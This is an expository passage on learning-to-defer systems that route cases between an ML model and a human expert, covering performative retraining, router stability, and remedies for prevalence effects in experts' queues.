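If the expert sees no hard cases, no new data can correct the router's low estimate, and it will keep excluding them. If the organisation adds a few hard cases as a check, the expert gets nearly 80% of them right because s is close to 0, and the next router defers all the hard cases again. With repeated retraining, the number of correct decisions would then alternate between 912 and 922, averaging 917, which is worse than the 920 the model achieves alone.

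Suppose instead that the router defers 200 easy cases along with the 200 hard ones. The hard share falls to 0.5, and the expert's accuracy on hard cases rises to 74%, above the model's 72%. The system now makes 926 correct decisions, 14 more than when it defers only the hard cases. Of those 14, 12 come from better decisions on the hard cases and 2 from the easy cases. A router that compares the expert with the model case by case would miss most of this benefit. However, the organisation uses 400 expert consultations to gain 6 correct decisions over the model alone.

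### Stable routers and the best router

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the data on which the model will later train or be judged. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out its two notions of a good model. Applied to deferral, let L(r', r) be the error rate that router r' would have if the expert's accuracy stayed as it is under router r. Then:

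- a router r is stable if no other router r' has a lower L(r', r), so retraining on its own data leaves it unchanged;
- the best router is the one with the lowest L(r, r), its error rate once the expert has responded to it.

With 200 places, a stable router must make the expert's advantage equal on both kinds of case. Otherwise, retraining would move places from one kind to the other. The advantage is 0.08 − 0.12s on hard cases and 0.01 on easy ones, so they are equal when s is about 0.58. The best router has a much lower hard share:

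| Router | Hard cases deferred | Easy cases deferred | Expert's accuracy on hard cases | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 920 |
| Defers only hard cases | 200 | 0 | 68% | 912 |
| Stable | 117 | 83 | 73% | 922 |
| Best with 200 places | 58 | 142 | 76.5% | 924 |

The two differ because each hard case makes the expert slightly worse on the other hard cases. Suppose the best router replaced one more easy case with a hard one. The expert's advantage is 4.5 points on the hard case and 1 point on the easy one, so the swap directly gains 0.035 correct decisions. But it also raises the hard share by 0.005, which lowers the expert's accuracy by 0.06 points on each of the 58 hard cases already in the queue. That loses 0.035 correct decisions, which cancels the gain. Ordinary retraining counts only the gain, so it keeps adding hard cases.

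Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from the best and propose directly minimising the performative risk, which here is L(r, r). They identify conditions under which this risk is convex, so that any local minimum is also the global minimum. In the example, the number of errors, 78 − 14s + 24s², is convex in s, so an organisation that knew the expert's response could easily find the best share.

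Even when the router is stable, the expert may also work differently than before it was deployed. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of deploying a system from the effect of replacing one version with another. For a stable system, retraining has close to no effect, but deployment may have a large one. Under the stable router in the table, the expert is 4.6 points less accurate on hard cases than in unrouted work. Someone who compared only successive versions of the router would not see this drop.

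The system can also have several stable points of different quality. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) studied a company whose model recommends answers to people and then learns from their final decisions. If people improve on the recommendations, each new model is better than the last until quality levels off. If people make the recommendations worse, quality declines with each version. Because the company treats human decisions as the truth, it cannot tell these two cases apart using its usual measure of accuracy.

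Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 participants solve knapsack problems, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Participants received recommendations of varying quality and improved on many of them. From these data, the researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. Financial incentives did not improve the results.

The experiment provided advice on every problem and did not include deferral. The problem with labels would still arise with deferral if an organisation treated the expert's decisions on deferred cases as the true answers. The expert would then be scored as always right on those cases, and retraining the router could not reveal a fall in accuracy from 77.6% to 68%.

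### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues also proved a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. It involves three quantities:

- ε, the most that the data can change per unit of change in the model;
- β, which limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change as the data or the model changes;
- γ, the least curvature of the training loss, which determines how firmly it holds the model near its minimum.

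Retraining converges if ε < γ / β, which means the data shift little enough in response to the model and the model changes gradually enough as the data shift. The alternating router in the example violates this condition because its training loss has no curvature, so a small change in the expert's estimated accuracy can move all 200 places at once.

A penalty can supply the missing curvature. If the current hard share is s, a new share s' appears to gain 0.01 + s'(0.07 − 0.12s) correct decisions per consultation. Suppose the training objective subtracts (γ/2)(s' − 0.5)² from this gain, which discourages shares far from one half. Retraining then chooses

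s' = 0.5 + (0.07 − 0.12s) / γ,

limited to values between 0 and 1. Each change in s changes the next share by 0.12/γ times as much, in the opposite direction, so retraining converges if γ is greater than 0.12:

| γ | Hard share after each retraining, starting from 20% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73%, 41%, 60%, 49% | Settles at 53% |
| 0.1 | 96%, 5%, 100%, 0% | Alternates between 100% and 0% |

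At a hard share of 53%, the system makes about 923 correct decisions, still one fewer than with the best router. The penalty makes retraining converge, but the point it converges to depends on the penalty as well as on the expert. It would also help if the expert's accuracy fell more slowly as s rises. If it fell by 0.06 per unit of s instead of 0.12, retraining would converge even with γ = 0.1.

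### Routers that track a changing expert

A router can track the expert's accuracy and adjust when it changes, instead of predicting the expert's response. Mou and colleagues replace the expert's fixed chance of being right in the optimal rule, P(m = y | x), with the chance at step t of a session, P_t(m_t = y | x). The system then defers more when the expert is doing well than when the expert is doing badly.

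The router has two versions. One learns a separate deferral score for each step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. At every step, the network receives the features of the current case and whether the expert's last known answer was right. In use, the system receives this feedback only for deferred cases, so it keeps the last known result between deferrals.

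The main test used CIFAR-10 images and simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. System accuracy, averaged over sessions of 50 images, was as follows:

| Annotator imitated | Standard learning to defer | Separate score per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

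When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers instead, the recurrent network improved on the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The last gain was not statistically significant, since each annotator had given only 200 answers. Both versions also outperformed the standard method on abusive tweets and on chest X-rays read by a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week.

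Most of the gain came from the pattern of decline that the network had learned in training. Withholding all information about the expert's results reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Relying on the learned pattern is a weakness if routing causes the decline, because training data collected without routing would not show it. Only the expert's recent results could reveal such a decline. When one simulated expert's accuracy temporarily fell by an extra 15 points, using those results raised the system's accuracy by 0.58 points.

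The simulated expert's accuracy depends only on the step. It is the same at step 40 whether the router has deferred 5 earlier cases or 35, and whether those cases were easy or hard. The method therefore learns when the expert becomes less accurate, but not that its own deferrals might be the cause.

In the 1,000-case example, such a router would detect that the expert was failing on hard cases and stop deferring them. It would then receive no evidence that the expert had recovered. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers cannot detect an improvement, and they suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback. In the example, that feedback would put the expert's accuracy at nearly 80%, so the router would fill the queue with hard cases again.

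### Online deferral with several experts

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build this kind of exploration into an algorithm that learns as cases arrive. Several experts may be available, and both their availability and their accuracy can change. For each case, the algorithm:

1. scores every possible answer and every available expert;
2. usually takes the option with the highest score, but with a small probability chooses at random among all the options;
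3. learns whether the chosen answer or expert was right, but nothing about the other options;
4. divides this result by the probability of having chosen that option, and uses it to adjust the scores.

The division in the last step is a reweighting. An option that the algorithm had a 2% chance of choosing gets a weight of 50, to represent the many cases where the algorithm did not choose it. Random exploration gives every available option some chance of being chosen, so no expert disappears from the data.

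The main theoretical result bounds the algorithm's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed scoring rule in hindsight. Under the paper's assumptions, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per case halves when the number of cases rises eightfold. If one option is almost always clearly best, expected regret grows no faster than √T, and the bound on the average halves when the number of cases rises fourfold.

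In an experiment with 100,000 news articles and three simulated experts, each expert at first knew two of four topics and guessed on the others. Their knowledge gradually shifted to different topics. Dang and colleagues report that the experts were highly accurate on the articles the algorithm sent them. However, the theoretical guarantee does not cover the rule the experiment used to set the size of each adjustment.

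The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of cases, costs and available experts is fixed before the algorithm makes any random choice. The expert's accuracy may change over time, but not in response to deferral. Regret therefore compares the algorithm with other rules as if the expert would have behaved the same under them. If the expert responds to the queue, another rule would have produced different behaviour, and an algorithm with low regret may still be far from the best router. For example, if the router's data include only the expert's 68% accuracy, deferring no hard cases looks right, even though a mixed queue would do better.

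In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly and call it non-intervention. Asking an expert must not change the probabilities of the expert's answers or of the outcome, just as a forecast does not affect the weather. Their method learns to correct an expert's numerical answers before using them, so an expert whose forecasts are consistently too high can still be useful.

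Such corrections might also help when an expert becomes predictably too reluctant to call routed cases positive. The expert would have to give a numerical rating instead of a yes or no, and the system would have to relearn the correction whenever a new router changed the expert's threshold. Montreuil and colleagues do not test this use.

### Routers that treat deferral as a cause

Some methods account for the consequences of their own deferrals. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, every deferred query joins a queue and may delay later ones. The router defers when the expected cost of the language model's error exceeds the cost of expert review plus the expected cost of the extra delay. A query that would go to an expert when the queue is empty may therefore stay with the model when the queue is long. However, the method assumes that the experts are always right, so deferral affects only how soon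 they answer.

That system estimates the language model's reliability only from the queries that experts review. If early results make the estimate too high, the system stops deferring and gets no more data to correct it. To prevent this, the algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate until it has enough evidence, so it defers more at first. A router with little data on the expert's accuracy could similarly use a high estimate of it, so that a few early errors do not permanently stop the router from deferring.

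Zhang and colleagues simulate experts who tire with each case they handle, so deferring a case changes the expert's accuracy on later ones. Their system, FALCON, keeps a count ρ of the cases the expert has judged in the session and models the expert's accuracy as a function w(ρ). Each deferral raises ρ by 1. The router learns by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and is rewarded for every correct decision in the session. It can therefore learn to leave a case to the AI, even when the expert would judge it slightly better, so that the expert is less tired for harder cases later.

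An organisation can set lower and upper limits on the share of cases that FALCON defers. During training, a penalty on deferral grows while the share is above the upper limit, and a reward for deferral grows while it is below the lower one. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the model handles about 40% of cases itself. Across four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than the standard methods at every level of deferral. It was trained on many randomly generated fatigue curves, so it could also work with simulated experts whose curves were not in its training data.

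FALCON comes closest to modelling a(x, r), but it counts hard and easy cases as equal work. It limits the number of deferred cases but not their mix. No published router appears to model an expert who responds to the queue's prevalence or difficulty.

A limit on the mix would fit into the same kind of optimisation. Let hard(x) be 1 for a hard case and 0 for an easy one. Requiring hard cases to make up at most a share σ of the queue is equivalent to

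E[ r(x) × (hard(x) − σ) ] ≤ 0.

If b(x) is the model's accuracy, the router can then rank cases by

a(x, r) − b(x) − λ × (hard(x) − σ),

where training adjusts λ until the queue meets the limit. Each hard case pays a charge of λ(1 − σ), and each easy case receives a bonus of λσ. In the example, with σ = 0.29 and λ = 0.035, the score is about 2 points for both kinds of case. The router then has no reason to move away from the best mix of 58 hard and 142 easy cases.

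To choose σ, the organisation has to know how the expert responds to different mixes. It cannot learn this from the records of a single router, so it would have to vary the queue deliberately. At 80% power and a 5% significance level, detecting the difference between 77.6% accuracy at a hard share of 20% and 68% at 100% takes about 330 hard cases in each queue. Detecting the smaller difference between shares of 20% and 50% takes about 2,200 in each. Comparing extreme queues needs far fewer cases, but it would not show whether accuracy declines steadily between them or drops suddenly at some point.

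## Arranging the expert's queue to offset the shift

An organisation that can't predict how its expert will respond to a router can change the expert's work instead of the router. It can add cases to the queue, give feedback, tell the expert how common positives are, or ask for answers in a form that it can correct later. None of the experiments below involved a live router, and most aimed to help people find rare targets, whereas many routers make positives more common in the queue.

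### High-prevalence practice

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, writes that his group tried various remedies for the prevalence effect, mostly with baggage X-rays, and that most failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the group tried seven remedies in its 2007 study, including pairing searchers, forcing slower responses and adding common targets, and only one improved the detection of rare targets.

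Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, explain some of the failures. A second searcher added little because both people tended to miss the same targets. Common targets helped people find a rare one only if they belonged to the same category. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

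In simple searches, people sometimes answer "no" too quickly and realise their mistake at once. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people caught many of these errors when they could correct their last answer. Chen and Howe note that this option does not help in more difficult searches.

*Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010) reports that the successful remedy in a search for guns and knives was bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. Bursts failed at first because observers lowered their decision thresholds when targets were common and raised them again as soon as targets became rare. The researchers then gave feedback only during the 40-trial bursts. Observers missed 21% of targets in the low-prevalence periods, compared with 45% without the practice and 18% at high prevalence. The change probably worked because observers had less evidence between bursts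 that targets had become rare again.

The practice took time and increased false alarms. In the version Chen and Howe describe, observers did 400 practice trials alongside 1,000 real ones, and d' stayed about the same. Later studies of cytologists and airport screeners found that bursts of practice also raised d'. But Chen and Howe warn that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

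Officers in the airport study examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many prohibited objects. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they detected more in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. When Wolfe wrote his review, his group had not yet had a chance to try the method in radiology.

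### Seeding known positives

An organisation can also mix known positives into the queue. To raise prevalence from q to t, it must add (t − q) / (1 − t) positives for every real case, so going from 1% to 50% nearly doubles the workload.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared seeding and bursts in a search for the letter T among Ls, where 10% of 250 real displays contained a T. Participants also saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either in one burst, with a T in half of them, or scattered among the real displays, with a T in all of them. Both methods improved detection by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

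The seeded targets had to resemble the real ones. When participants searched for either a T or an O and every seeded target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that, with seeding, participants looked first at letters that resembled the more common seeded target, which helps explain this result. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them also fell, from 17.8% to 12.5%. Seeding a routed queue with obvious cancers might similarly make radiologists better at finding obvious cancers but not the subtle ones that the router defers.

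Seeding helped even without feedback, though only for the target that appeared most often. People who find a T know they have found one, so they can learn from their own answers how common Ts are. An expert judging ambiguous scans may not be able to learn this way.

Airports already seed screeners' queues using Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners when they have detected an inserted image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. The probe-trial paper cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, relative to airports that did not, and screeners found their work more engaging. The improved detection could be due to training, motivation or a change in how often screeners expect to see threats. Performance data are classified,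 so outside researchers cannot easily tell which settings work best.

Chen and Howe tested whether seeding could replace a second reader. Under double reading, two people examined every image, and 4% of images contained a target. Under seeding, one person examined each image, and the researchers used the readings saved by dropping the second reader on extra images that contained a target, which raised prevalence to 44%. They told participants about the extra targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

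In the first experiment, the odds were about 11 to 1 that seeding had made the threshold more liberal, but only about 3 to 1 that it had raised d'. Participants also took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, so reducing the number of readings saved less time than intended. In a second experiment with more realistic images, detections and false alarms both increased, while d' stayed about the same. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, but Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

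### Mixing in easy cases

Unlike seeded positives, easy cases can reduce the share of hard cases without changing prevalence. In the 1,000-case example, adding 200 easy cases made the expert more accurate on the hard ones but doubled the number of consultations.

That example assumed how the expert would respond, and the experiments on seeding give reasons for caution. Easy positives may draw the expert's attention to features that hard positives lack. Easy negatives lower prevalence, so an expert who notices the change may raise their threshold and miss more hard positives. To change only the queue's difficulty, an organisation should add easy positives and easy negatives in the queue's existing proportions.

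### Choosing which cases give feedback

People learn from feedback how common positives are among the cases that receive it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). Observers had more conservative thresholds at low prevalence, and the difference was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Prevalence had no consistent effect on d'. Smaller studies reported larger threshold shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

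Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an organisation could use this response to reduce misses in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 annotators judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells. They received no feedback on two-thirds of the images, 20% of which were blasts in every condition. On the remaining third, they saw the correct answer after each judgement, and these images determined who won prizes.

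The researchers varied the share of feedback images that showed blasts (20% or 50%) and the way annotators responded (a yes-or-no answer or a probability given with a slider). The platform randomly assigned its users to the four combinations, each of which had 67 to 75 annotators.

The next table gives approximate error rates on the images without feedback when 20% of the feedback images were blasts. "Pooled" means the average of nine people's answers, and an average above 50% counts as a positive:

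| Answers | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individual, probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individual, probability recalibrated for each person | 58% | 3% |
| Pooled, yes or no | 28% | Below 3% |
| Pooled, probability | Between 9% and 28% | Below 3% |
| Pooled, recalibrated for each person | 55% | Below 3% |
| Pooled, recalibrated for each person and again after pooling | 9% | 3% |

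When half of the feedback images were blasts, the miss rate was lower and the false alarm rate higher for every kind of answer, and the two rates were much closer together. Blasts rose only from 20% to 30% of all the images an annotator saw. This suggests that feedback had more influence than the extra blasts themselves, although no group worked without feedback.

When there are four negatives for every blast, a 20-point fall in the miss rate leaves the total number of errors unchanged if the false-alarm rate rises by 5 points. Balanced feedback is therefore most useful when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on a separate set of cases with the same prevalence as the real work.

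Some researchers have gone further and distorted the feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made participants too willing to report cancer. False feedback would mislead experts about their own performance, but an organisation can choose which true answers to show them.

### Asking for probabilities

Asking experts for probabilities lets an organisation set the decision threshold itself. If experts answer only yes or no, a 45% suspicion and a 5% suspicion both become "no". Asking for probabilities did little to reduce individual annotators' misses, because the researchers still counted anything below 50% as a "no", but it reduced misses in the pooled answers, where a few strong suspicions could outweigh several weak doubts.

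Annotators also need a reason to report what they believe. The platform used a quadratic scoring rule, under which people get their best expected score by giving their honest probability. A hospital would have to train its experts to use a probability scale, and giving a number may take longer than saying yes or no.

### Log-odds recalibration

An organisation can correct probabilities after the expert has given them. Epping and colleagues used this formula, where p is the original probability and f(p) is the corrected one:

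ln( f(p) / (1 − f(p)) ) = α × ln( p / (1 − p) ) + β

The number β moves all the answers up or down. An α above 1 makes them more extreme, and an α between 0 and 1 makes them more moderate. The researchers chose α and β for each annotator to fit the corrected probabilities as closely as possible to the true answers on the feedback images.

This made individual misses worse because a calibrated probability takes prevalence into account. If only 20% of images are blasts, an annotator with moderate skill should seldom be more than 50% sure that an image is a blast. At the midpoints of the published ranges, overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 86%, even though misses rose to 58%. Epping and colleagues add that individual corrections can be unstable. An annotator who completed the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 with feedback, and only 13 or so of those were blasts.

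Pooling the answers created another problem. When nine people each think an image is 36% likely to show a blast, they have more evidence between them than any one of them has alone, but their average is still 36%. In one set of pooled answers, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. The researchers solved this by fitting the formula again to the pooled answers on the feedback images.

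If α and β are both 2.5 (invented values), a pooled answer of 36% becomes 74%, and one of 10% becomes 5%. Every pooled answer above 27% then counts as a positive. In the experiment, the second correction reduced misses from about 55% to 9% and left false alarms at about 3%.

The second correction does not change the order of the pooled answers, so for yes-or-no decisions it has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. A hospital with one expert per case could also choose a lower cut-off. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should treat a calibrated probability of 10% or more as positive. Individual recalibration would then be useful, even though it gave poor results with a 50% cut-off.

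The cases used to fit the formula should resemble the queue. If they have prevalence g and the queue has prevalence q, but positives and negatives otherwise look the same, the organisation should add

ln( q / (1 − q) ) − ln( g / (1 − g) )

to β. Moving from 10% to 40% adds 1.79, which raises a calibrated probability of 20% to 60%. If the deferred cases are also harder, this adjustment is not enough, and the organisation needs true answers for a sample of them.

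### Stated prevalence and majority votes

Telling experts the queue's prevalence takes almost no effort, but it can increase the kind of error that matters most. Epping and colleagues reanalysed data from Trueblood and colleagues' blast-cell experiments, in which students knew the prevalence but got no feedback. At 10% prevalence, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

This may have been a reasonable way to pursue the wrong goal. At 10% prevalence, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 who weighted misses and false alarms equally would miss 54% of positives. An organisation that tells its experts the prevalence should therefore also tell them how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

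Adding readers did not solve the problem, because a majority vote makes an error more common when each reader makes it more than half the time. If readers each miss 51.1% of blasts and err independently, a majority vote of three readers misses 51.6% and a vote of seven misses 52.4%. Misses also rose with the number of readers in the students' data. When 90% of images were blasts, false alarms rose in the same way, because individual students called more than half of the non-blast cells blasts. At the less extreme prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, majority votes generally reduced both kinds of error.

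Requiring fewer votes to call a case positive could reduce misses. Suppose seven independent readers each miss 51.1% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives, a rate invented for this example. Requiring three votes instead of four would reduce the group's misses from 52% to about 25%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

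### Remedies for a queue with more positives

When a router raises the prevalence of positive cases in the queue, an expert who keeps their old threshold is usually too reluctant to call cases positive. Accurate feedback on deferred cases should move the threshold in the right direction, as it did for professionals in the blast-cell study. Brief practice could also prepare an expert for the new queue if the practice cases match its prevalence and difficulty. Both remedies require correct answers, which may take years to obtain in cancer screening.

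Seeding more positives is less suitable because it could make the expert's threshold too liberal. Wolfe and Van Wert found that false alarms increased when 98% of simulated bags contained a target (abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, 2010). In a queue with very high prevalence, it would be better to add known negatives with feedback. But restoring the old prevalence would undo much of the saving from routing, since returning a queue of 100 cases from 50% to 10% positive would take 400 extra negatives.

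Telling experts the prevalence in their queue is an easy first step, especially for those who would otherwise expect an even mix or the prevalence of their unrouted work. But the full threshold shift is too large if the expert's own evidence already includes what the router used to select the case. Recalibrating on a random sample of deferred cases avoids this problem because it uses the expert's results in the queue. It can correct answers that are too low or too high, but the organisation must repeat it whenever the router or the expert's behaviour changes.

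If a router leaves the expert with fewer positives by removing the likely ones, the original remedies for rare targets apply directly. Adding known positives to the queue, or having the expert practice on sets where positives are common, could then reduce misses, but would require extra readings and probably cause more false alarms.
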